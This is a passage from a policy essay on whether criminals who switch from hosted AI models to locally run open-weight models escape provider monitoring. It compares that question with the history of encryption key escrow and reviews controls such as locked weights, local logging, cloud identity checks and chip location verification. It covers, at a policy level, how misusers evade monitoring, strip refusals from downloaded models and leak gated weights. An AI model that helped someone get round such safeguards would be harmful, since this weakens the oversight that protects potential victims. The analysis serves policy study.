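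Tech Against Terrorism tested the claim that AI models only repeat what a web search would find. For each request, it used software to collect from the web what a competent person could find in a similar time, then compared that material with the model's answer. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the search had found. One such answer is a low threshold for a model that faced many requests, but the result is still evidence against the claim.

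Harm across the population is harder to see. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is useful evidence against the most alarming forecasts. But the polls asked individuals, so they would miss most attacks on companies, and the second poll came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three months is also a short time for criminals to learn new tools.

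For monitoring, the right comparison is between the same person using a local model and using a hosted one. A misuser who moves escapes detection but also gives up some capability, so moving could even reduce the harm they do. Let *u* be how useful the local model is to the criminal, as a share of the hosted model's usefulness. Let *d* be the chance that the provider detects them, and *s* the chance that a detection prevents the crime. If harm is proportional to usefulness, moving increases the expected harm only when

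*u* > 1 − *d* × *s*

With a 50% chance of detection and a 40% chance that detection prevents the crime, the right-hand side is 0.8. Moving to a local model then makes things worse only if that model is more than 80% as useful as the hosted one. A small model on a laptop may fall short of that for hacking a bank but easily exceed it for writing threats. The local model could be more useful than the hosted one (*u* above 1) if someone has removed its refusals and the hosted model would have refused.

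Monitoring also misses much misuse, which makes *d* smaller. The criminal who used Claude Code reached 17 organisations before Anthropic stopped the operation, and others use stolen keys to hide their identity. If *d* × *s* is only 5%, a misuser's move to an equally capable local model reduces safety only slightly, because monitoring was preventing little harm. The argument that displacement is a grave danger therefore depends on monitoring working well, and providers have not published the figures that would settle whether it does.

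### How investigators can still find a local user

A local model hides the prompts, but most crimes also leave evidence elsewhere. Police who suspect someone can seize the computer, and Murtuza found in tests that popular programs for running local models often leave prompts on the disk. A person who rents a cloud machine to run a larger model leaves payment and account records. A bomb maker has to buy or steal the ingredients, and shops can report suspicious purchases. A fraudster has to receive the money, which banks can trace, and the victims can complain. In the Wisconsin case, the social network could still be monitored even though the model could not.

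These routes reduce the true loss. Return to the 100 misusers among the first million movers. If other evidence exposes 60 of them whatever model they use, and exposure by one route is independent of exposure by the other, the two together would have exposed 80, since

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

After the move, the other evidence still exposes 60. Fifty detections have disappeared, but only 20 more people go entirely unnoticed.

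However, the timing of evidence can matter more than the total amount. Victims complain after the harm, and police usually seize a laptop only after they suspect someone, but a provider can sometimes see a plan before anyone acts on it. Losing provider monitoring therefore matters least for crimes such as fraud, which need victims and payments from the start and often continue for months. It matters more when an offender makes abuse images and never shares them, because no platform or victim sees anything. It may matter most with a lone attacker who already owns a gun and has told nobody but the model.

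## Key escrow and backdoors in encryption policy

Since the early 1990s, governments have sought a built-in way for investigators to access encrypted calls and messages, because what someone typed or said in private can be the main evidence of a crime. Governments call this exceptional access, and critics call it a backdoor. The history of these attempts is the best guide to whether a similar rule could work for AI models.

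### How the Clipper chip was meant to work

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Blaze (2011) recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the US government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a different encryption system, the Clipper chip, which AT&T agreed to use. The government announced it in April 1993.

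The Clipper chip used key escrow, in which a trusted third party holds copies of the encryption keys. NIST, the US standards institute, issued the design as a voluntary standard meant to give people privacy while preserving lawful wiretaps. The chip ran a secret cipher, Skipjack, in tamper-resistant hardware, so outsiders could not check how strong the cipher was.

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key, the unit key. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a session key, a temporary key for that call only. Each phone then had to receive a 128-bit block from the other before it would decrypt anything. This block was the Law Enforcement Access Field:

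access field = serial number (32 bits) + encrypted session key (80 bits) + checksum (16 bits)

The checksum let the receiving chip test whether the field was valid. The sending chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, then encrypted the whole field with another key that all Clipper chips shared.

Police with a court order would record the call and the field together. They would use the shared key to read the chip's serial number from the field, then send the number to two government agencies, each of which held one share of that chip's unit key. The combined shares would give police the unit key, which they would use to decrypt the session key and then the call.

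The agencies' shares combined by an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

unit key = share A ⊕ share B

With four-bit keys, for example, if share A is 1010 and share B is 0110, the unit key is 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. Someone who stole only share A would learn nothing about the unit key, because every possible key would still fit some value of share B, so one corrupt agency could not read calls alone. But each phone kept the same unit key for all its calls, so anyone who obtained that key could decrypt every call they had recorded from the phone.

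Escrow also serves a different purpose from AI providers' monitoring. Jarvis and Martin point out in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that escrow was not meant to discover suspects, since police needed probable cause and a warrant before they could get a key. An escrow scheme for AI chats would let investigators read the prompts of someone they already suspected, but by itself it would not have flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

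### Why escrow failed

In 1994, Blaze found a design flaw that let people use Clipper's encryption while making the government's access useless. The discovery made the front page of the *New York Times*, but he thinks escrow would have failed even without it.

Few people had a reason to buy a Clipper phone. It cost over $1,000, while ordinary software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost. Criminals had even less reason to buy one, because the government had announced that it could tap the phone. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip, and the government had promised to buy a significant quantity itself.

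The government's main leverage was over exports. Americans could legally use any encryption at home, but the law classed it as a munition, so selling strong encryption abroad required a licence. Many companies sold the weak version of a product everywhere rather than make two versions. Clipper was supposed to attract companies because they could export its strong encryption.

Foreign companies faced no such rule. In June 1993, an American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including officials, executives and campaigners. Most thought the industry's fear of losing foreign customers was the biggest reason escrow failed. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's inter-agency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest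 factor".

Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, was less convinced by the companies' argument. He suggested that each country could have held the keys for products sold there, and said "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that foreigners would refuse to buy. The interviews are therefore good evidence that officials believed the claim, but not that it was true.

Free software probably mattered less at the time than people now assume. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), spread around the world despite the export rules, and Crypto Museum attributes Clipper's failure to the wide availability of strong encryption. But Jarvis and Martin's interviewees remembered PGP as far too difficult for ordinary people. Baker said the NSA would happily have let small developers write encryption software if it could have guaranteed that no company earning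 more than $10 million a year would. His remark and WhatsApp's later switch to encryption by default both suggest that the encryption large companies build into popular products matters more than the tools enthusiasts can install.

The Clinton administration revived key escrow in 1996 under the name "key recovery", this time allowing private companies to hold the keys. Export rules then allowed only 40-bit encryption, but companies that promised to build key recovery could export 56-bit encryption for two years. Trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop key recovery, although it is unclear how many intended to deliver it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support escrow in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected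 it that October. By the end of the decade, the US had relaxed its export rules and given up on escrow.

### A wiretap law for phone companies

Congress had more success with a narrower rule. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required phone companies to design their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. It authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment. Regulators later extended the requirement to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

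CALEA did not require phone companies to decrypt calls that customers had encrypted themselves. It also exempted information services such as email. These limits made the law easier to pass and to obey, but they mean it does not cover most of today's encrypted messaging.

### Apple against the FBI

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but could not unlock it. Apple did not have a key to the phone, so in February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered the company to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode.

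Apple refused. It argued that complying would mean weakening encryption on all its phones, according to *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K.* by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2025). The government replied that its request concerned only one phone. No court settled the argument, because the FBI dropped the case after announcing in March that an outside party had found a way into the phone. The police got their evidence without a backdoor, but only because someone knew of a flaw that Apple had not fixed.

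### The UK's order to Apple

The UK has since used a law that goes much further than CALEA. Under its Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. The notice does not itself authorise any surveillance. The company may not reveal that it has received one.

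In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups end to end. The keys stay on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even if a court orders it to. The notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Green argued that a version for Britain alone would have been hard to keep secret, because researchers comparing the software would notice the difference.

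Apple withdrew the setting from the UK later that month instead of building a way into it. After pressure from the Trump administration, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but Britain seems to have narrowed it instead. On 1 October, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as covering only UK users. Apple challenged it in July 2026. Two civil-liberties groups, Privacy International and Liberty, had begun their own challenge in March 2025 (Privacy International, *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*).

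The government refused throughout to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, confirmed that one did. Its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had to settle this before deciding how much of the case to hear in public. They have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. People in the UK who had not turned the setting on before Apple withdrew it still cannot do so.

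*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who compared the power to a judge's power to authorise a search of a criminal's home or car. The spokesperson added that the government never has direct access to a company's data. This fairly describes how police would use the power. But Apple responded by withdrawing the protection from law-abiding British users as well as suspects, whereas a search of one house does not make other people's homes less secure.

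### The security case against exceptional access

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the best-known technical argument against all such schemes. Many of its 15 authors had examined key escrow in 1997, and several are inventors of modern encryption.

Critics of exceptional access argue that it would undo forward secrecy. A system with forward secrecy deletes each decryption key immediately after use, so a thief who breaks into a server today cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access requires someone to keep a lasting way to recover those messages, such as the unit key in the Clipper chip.

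Requiring developers to give police access would also make software more complicated. New features can interact unexpectedly with old ones, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add access features to their products. Because police would use these features secretly, outside researchers would find them harder to test.

Escrowed keys would attract thieves. Security engineers normally protect very valuable keys by storing them offline or dividing them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues think police demands for fast access would make this impractical. As an example of the risk, they cite Chinese agents who hacked a Google database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their spies the US was watching.

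Their last objection concerns which governments would get access. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, the Chinese government could demand the same access as the British one. Each additional government also increases the security risk. If each keyholder has a probability *p* of losing its keys in a given year, and the losses are independent, then

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

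where *n* is the number of keyholders and *t* the number of years. With an invented risk of 1% a year, a single keyholder has an 18% chance of losing its keys within 20 years. With ten keyholders, the chance that at least one does so is 87%.

This argument gives better grounds for thinking that the risk would increase than for estimating by how much. The FBI and the British government had described what they wanted only in general terms, so Abelson and colleagues had no specific design to test. Jarvis and Martin add that officials in the 1990s were probably asking whether the extra evidence was worth the risk, so they could accept that escrow created a weakness and still think it worthwhile.

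In the Greek wiretapping affair of 2004–05, intruders used a feature designed for police access. They planted software in Vodafone Greece's network and tapped the mobile phones of the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other people, according to *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007). The network's Ericsson equipment came with parts of a police wiretapping feature already installed. Vodafone had never paid to activate it, but the intruders' software switched it on, according to *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006).

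The affair strongly supports the worry about concentrated targets, since the feature was dangerous even though no Greek police force was using it. The attack also took rare skill. The Register (2007) reports that the planted program ran to 6,500 lines in a specialised programming language. Vodafone erased crucial logs and removed the planted software before investigators could watch it working, so better record-keeping might have helped. A defender of exceptional access could reasonably blame poor management as well as the feature itself.

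The Salt Typhoon intrusions are a more recent test. In autumn 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American phone companies. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, from which a foreign spy agency could learn whom the FBI was watching.

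Both Green and Preneel, in *The ongoing crypto wars*, treat the intrusions as a warning about wiretapping systems. The official statement supports a narrower conclusion, since it did not say that the hackers got in through CALEA equipment or that phone networks without that equipment would have been safe. But the hackers evidently considered the surveillance information valuable enough to steal. Green notes that even the FBI now recommends encrypted messaging.

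Neither case involved stolen escrow keys or broken encryption. The intruders could reach only the networks they had entered, but a stolen master key would let a thief read messages from every service that used it.

### The evidence for "going dark"

Law enforcement agencies call the loss of readable evidence "going dark". Their early forecasts were badly wrong. According to Abelson and colleagues, an FBI unit warned in 1992 that within three years police would be able to understand at most 40% of wiretaps, and perhaps none. But the Mercatus Center (2016) found that encryption defeated police in only 15 of 32,539 wiretaps from 2001 to 2014.

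That is no longer true. The table's 2010 figures come from Blaze, its 2020 figures from JD Supra's *Warranted Wiretapping*, and its later figures from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report*.

| Year | Wiretaps reported | Encryption encountered | Police could not decrypt | Undecrypted share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
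| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The 2025 share of wiretaps in which police encountered encryption may be too low, because prosecutors supplied no details for 329 of that year's wiretaps. Excluding those, the share is 35%. But encryption did not necessarily ruin every wiretap in which police encountered it, because they may have understood other calls and texts on the same line. The courts do not count how many investigations failed.

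Before the rise, FBI official Amy Hess argued that wiretap figures understate the problem. She said that agents do not pursue a wiretap if they expect the target to use encryption, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). The total number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, as her argument would predict, but the fall had other causes too. The Drug Enforcement Administration's total dropped from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025 largely because it had finished clearing a backlog of old cases.

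The FBI has damaged its own case by exaggerating how many locked devices it could not open. It claimed nearly 7,800 in the year to September 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the lower number could include devices from many serious criminal cases, but legislators cannot judge the trade-off without accurate figures from the agency asking for new powers.

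Some engineers have tried to design police access that avoids Clipper's problems. In 2018, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed that every phone store its own passcode, encrypted so that only the manufacturer could recover it. Police would need both a warrant and the phone itself. Opening the phone this way would permanently freeze its contents, so police could not unlock it secretly or alter the evidence.

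Ozzie's plan would make mass surveillance much harder than Clipper would have, because it would require physical possession of each phone. Critics replied that the manufacturer would have to guard a key to perhaps a billion phones while using it constantly for police in many countries. They also doubted that anyone could build hardware secure enough to guarantee the freeze.

The same year, two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested leaving the encryption intact and having messaging companies silently add the police to a suspect's chat as an invisible member, which critics called a "ghost". In 2019, a group of companies and civil-liberties organisations, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, replied that messaging companies would have to deceive their users about who was in the conversation. Once an app could hide a member, nobody could fully trust its list of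 members, and a hacker might use the same feature.

Other proposals would check content on the device before encryption, without requiring access to the keys, as Apple once planned for photos and the EU has proposed for messages.

According to Martin, the GCHQ officials also argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they learned that such access existed. If they were right, few criminals would switch and a ghost would be useful for years. The market for encrypted phones suggests that they were too confident about organised crime. EncroChat, which sold such phones, charged about £1,500 for six months and had around 60,000 users in 2020. People who will pay that much to avoid the police would probably also put up with a slow local model.

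### What police used instead

Blaze argued in 2011 that encryption does little to stop investigators who already have a target. The text has to be readable somewhere, usually on a computer or phone at one end of the conversation, and police can seize or hack that device. Later wiretap figures weaken his argument, but the EncroChat operation is an example of what he meant. In 2020, French police used software on EncroChat phones to copy messages before they were encrypted. By June 2023, Europol had counted 6,558 arrests from the operation.

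The FBI went further and secretly helped run an encrypted phone company called Anom. Criminals used more than 12,000 of its devices, and by June 2021 police had made over 800 arrests. In both operations, police benefited because offenders had gathered on a service few others used. The same method would be much harder to justify on WhatsApp, where almost all users are innocent, and it would not find a lone attacker who talks to nobody.

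Police also collect records of who contacted whom, buy tools that unlock seized phones, and obtain cloud backups that the provider can read. These backups explain much of the UK government's interest in Advanced Data Protection. Tools that unlock phones usually depend on a flaw that the manufacturer has not repaired. While police keep the flaw secret, criminals may find it and use it against other phone owners.

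Wiretaps remain productive, at least as measured by arrests. The U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) shows 5,633 arrests from wiretap investigations in 2025, 3% more than in 2024, even though there were 24% fewer wiretaps. Convictions fell by 30%, but they often come years later, so a one-year change means little. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in police surveillance, although investigators encountered messages they could not decrypt in 486 cases.

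### Where access rules held

CALEA has lasted because phone companies cannot easily escape it. They were relatively few, they needed licences, and their exchanges and cables were in the United States. Customers who disliked the interception equipment had no unregulated phone network to join. A small number of manufacturers also supplied most of the exchanges, so changing a few designs could cover millions of lines. That concentration kept enforcement costs low, but it also helps explain how a Greek network came to contain a police interception feature that its owner had not bought.

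The UK's order worked less well, even though it applied to only one company. Apple controls its backup service and could remove a setting for a whole country within days. But it would not build the access the government reportedly wanted, and American pressure appears to have limited the demand to British users. Anyone in Britain can still encrypt a backup with free software and store it elsewhere.

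An access rule can be useful without reaching everyone, because many criminals are careless and use whatever came with their phone. Preneel objects that such a rule will not help against smart criminals and spies. Governments usually justify these powers by citing terrorists and organised criminals, some of whom are among the people most likely to avoid a service they know the police can read.

Clipper could have succeeded only if foreign companies had also adopted escrow and free encryption programs had stayed rare or hard to use. The US government had power over AT&T, which recalled its first encrypted phones when it adopted Clipper, and those first phones quickly disappeared from the market. The government had much less power over PGP. US Customs began investigating the program's export in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case three years later. By then people around the world had copies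 that nobody could recall. A company that hosts an AI model could comply with an access order much as AT&T did, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall those copies either.

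## Access, licensing and hardware controls for downloadable models

Police who tapped a Clipper phone could have recorded the encrypted call and decrypted it with the escrowed key. An escrowed key may not help with a local model, because the program can discard the prompt and answer when it finishes, leaving no record to decrypt.

Key escrow would help if the user had saved chats on an encrypted disk. The spare key would also open everything else on the disk, such as photos and tax returns, so this would be a rule about disks in general, much like Ozzie's plan for phones. A backdoor specific to local models would have to create a record that doesn't exist now, or give an outsider control over who can get or run the model.

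| Control | Who holds it | What it reveals about users |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights that need a licence to run | The developer, or whoever runs the licence server | Who ran the model, and when |
| Weights released only to vetted users | The developer, or the website that distributes the file | Who has a copy, and what they said it was for |
| Compulsory logging in local software | The software's makers, under a legal duty | Every prompt and answer, to anyone who can read the log |
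| Identity checks and workload monitoring | Cloud companies | Who rented the hardware, for how long, and roughly what kind of work it did |
| Chips that report their location or need authorisation | The chip's maker or a government | Where the chip is, and perhaps who owns it |
| Approval before release | A regulator | Nothing |

Only logging would record what providers can now see through monitoring. The other controls would be meant to keep dangerous people from using a capable model, without recording what anyone asks it.

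### Locked weights and vetted downloads

A developer could publish its weights in encrypted form. To run them, a program on the user's computer would contact a licence server, which would check the user's identity and send a decryption key that expired after, say, a month. Streaming services protect films in much the same way. A developer that learned of a crime could refuse to renew the criminal's licence, which would restore some of its power to ban people.

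In practice, a processor can use encrypted weights only after they are decrypted, because computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model. On an ordinary computer, the owner can then copy the decrypted weights from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could prevent this by decrypting them only inside sealed hardware. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has offered this on data-centre chips since its H100, but gaming cards generally lack it.

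Developers can instead release ordinary weights to people who pass a check. Meta tried this with LLaMA in February 2023, asking researchers to apply for access and approving them case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, so anyone could download them.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of 1,000 approved users has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the file, then

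chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

With ten users, the chance of a leak is only 1%. Vetting could therefore work for a dangerous model that only a few laboratories study, but a model with a mass audience would almost certainly leak. Locked weights have the same problem, because one person who extracts them can post an unlocked copy for everyone.

Licence terms without a technical lock to enforce them are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence prohibiting it. It proposes that openness depend on evidence of safety, and that developers withhold or restrict a model's weights when there is a credible threat of misuse.

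### Logging on the user's own machine

A law could require programs such as Ollama and LM Studio to keep a permanent record of prompts and answers. If the record stayed on the disk, nobody would be alerted to a planned attack, but police could read the record after seizing the computer. LM Studio already saved everything in Murtuza's tests, so such a law would change little for its users.

To raise an alarm in time, the software would have to send the log, or a warning based on it, to somebody else. The user would then lose the privacy of a local model and still get slower answers.

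Programmers could easily remove either kind of logging. llama.cpp is open-source, so anyone can delete the code that keeps the log and share the modified version. Writing a replacement isn't hard either. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that runs a Llama 2 model. A government could ban software that keeps no log, but it would struggle to find people who were using it offline.

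Logging by default would still catch some offenders, because many criminals pay little attention to settings, just as many MIT students took the first digital wallet on the list. But everyone else who left logging on would also have a permanent record of their questions, which a thief or an abusive partner could read.

### Identity checks at cloud companies

Someone who wants to run a very large model usually has to rent the hardware. Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews such proposals, most of which concern training, where customers are large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how to apply the rules to it in practice.

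Besides checking a customer's identity, a cloud company can monitor workloads by measuring how many processors the customer uses, how much power they draw and how data moves between them, without reading the data. The company can often use these measurements to tell a long training run from a model answering questions, but not to tell whether a model is writing ransomware or payroll software, because the hardware performs the same kind of calculation for both.

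Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that, for 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This does not show that they would stop a criminal. Ansari considers them ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings cover only commercial providers, not models run on home computers.

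In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule would not cover American criminals, and foreign criminals could rent from companies outside the US. Criminals already use stolen API keys to reach hosted models, and they could use stolen cloud accounts too. The checks would still make payment and account records more reliable for investigators.

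### Chips that report their location or need permission

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal. A server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer near the server.

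The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. Companies would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, above all to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Location checks could help in a case like that, but they don't reveal what a user in the United States asks a model.

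Under a stricter design, a chip would stop or slow down unless it regularly received a signed permit. A government could then disable hardware held by unauthorised users, but anyone who stole the signing key could also disable the computers of hospitals and banks. In August 2025, Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches and backdoors in its chips, citing Clipper as a warning. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, so Nvidia, like the encryption companies of the 1990s, had reason to fear that it would lose foreign customers.

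Old chips would remain in use for years. If owners replaced a fifth of the remaining old chips each year, about half would still be running after three years (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

### Laptops and data centres

Cloud and chip controls are much more effective for some models than for others. The main reason is memory:

gigabytes needed ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming card, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1,400 gigabytes. That would fill ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. Users can keep part of a model in slower memory, but answers then take much longer. To run Kimi K3 at a useful speed, they will probably have to deal with a cloud company or buy enough hardware to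 attract notice, whereas the smaller model runs on a computer they may already own.

Small models can also make up some of the difference by working for longer, so a criminal who is in no hurry could leave one running overnight on a laptop. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a technique that let a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba perform about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini.

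Controlling data-centre hardware therefore mainly delays home users rather than stopping them. Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single gaming card lagged closed models by 6 to 12 months, and that the best open-weight models lagged by 4 months. If both figures still hold, a new ability would reach home computers 2 to 8 months later than it reached people who can run the largest open-weight models, though this is a rough estimate because the figures are for different years. A delay of that length matters much more for hacking than for scams.

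### Approval before release

Requiring a regulator to approve models before release is the least intrusive of the controls, because the regulator doesn't need to monitor any users. But for open weights, the regulator has to make the right decision the first time, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

US policy in 2026 has concentrated on closed models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review that gives the government access to some models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly bars mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. In August, the White House told AI companies that the review would exclude American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*; Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded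 from US frontier model review*). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the review covers closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but open-weight models might have to undergo it later if their capabilities jumped.

The government has not published the framework for this review. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is still unclear, among other things, which models are covered. An exemption for open weights is defensible while American open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but it also means that the releases nobody can reverse receive the least scrutiny.

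The government has been much tougher on a company that hosts its own models. In June, it used export controls to force Anthropic to remove its Fable and Mythos models from public access. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Center for American Progress considers the supposedly voluntary system "de facto licensing" because of this action. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The June restriction worked because Anthropic could switch the models off, which a company that had published its weights could not do.

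The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of advanced models' weights, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this exemption gave developers a reason to publish their weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The Harvard Law Review explains that this also removed the export category that would have covered weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

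Several bills would go further than the voluntary review. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" but do not mention open weights, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover them. That depends largely on how it defines release. If publishing weights counts, developers would need approval before publication, which is the only time approval could have any effect on open weights. But if release means offering a service to customers, a developer could avoid approval by giving the model away.

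In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill expressly counts open-source release as deployment.

Other bills would affect open weights less directly:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Evaluators would test a model even before the company used it internally, so they would see it before anyone could publish it. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.
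- The FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text, Rep. Trahan's office's *The Frontier Act* (2026), excluded from catastrophic risk any information already public in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the marginal-risk test that defenders of open models favour, though the bill has since changed.
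- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). No developer can do that to copies on other people's computers, so unless the law made an exception, it could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of those systems.

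Any American approval law might also face a court challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends that a licensing system include free-speech protections.

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks, even if the model is open-weight. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor once released.

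Many models that fit on a home computer fall below the EU's threshold. A standard approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, a large amount for a model of that size, takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the threshold. Ansari adds that the threshold excludes inference, so it ignores whatever a small model gains by working for longer. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but once people have downloaded the weights, a recall could only stop further official downloads.

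### Suppliers, copies and foreign releases

CALEA lasted because there were few phone companies and their customers had nowhere else to go. Chips come closest to meeting those conditions, since Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips and very few factories can make them. There are many more cloud companies, but a country can regulate the ones on its own territory. Software for running models locally has almost no chokepoint, because any competent programmer can supply it.

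Copies already in circulation limit every control on distribution. Lambert and Brand counted two billion downloads. Even if only a tiny fraction of them led to a lasting copy, a new rule could not affect today's models, only how much better the next ones are.

Foreign releases are a harder obstacle for the United States in particular, because the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. By Raschka's count, if the US government had blocked every American open-weight release, the best downloadable model would still have been 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. An agreement that also stopped all foreign releases better than the best American model would have added 84 days to that lag.

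China has commercial reasons not to join such an agreement. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away, selling the technology around them and profiting from the resulting dependence. Those incentives could change if more developers start charging, as Moonshot now does with large hosting businesses, or if Beijing decides its best models are too dangerous to publish. Until then, an approval rule in one country mainly determines whose open-weight models people download.

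### Whether extra effort deters misusers

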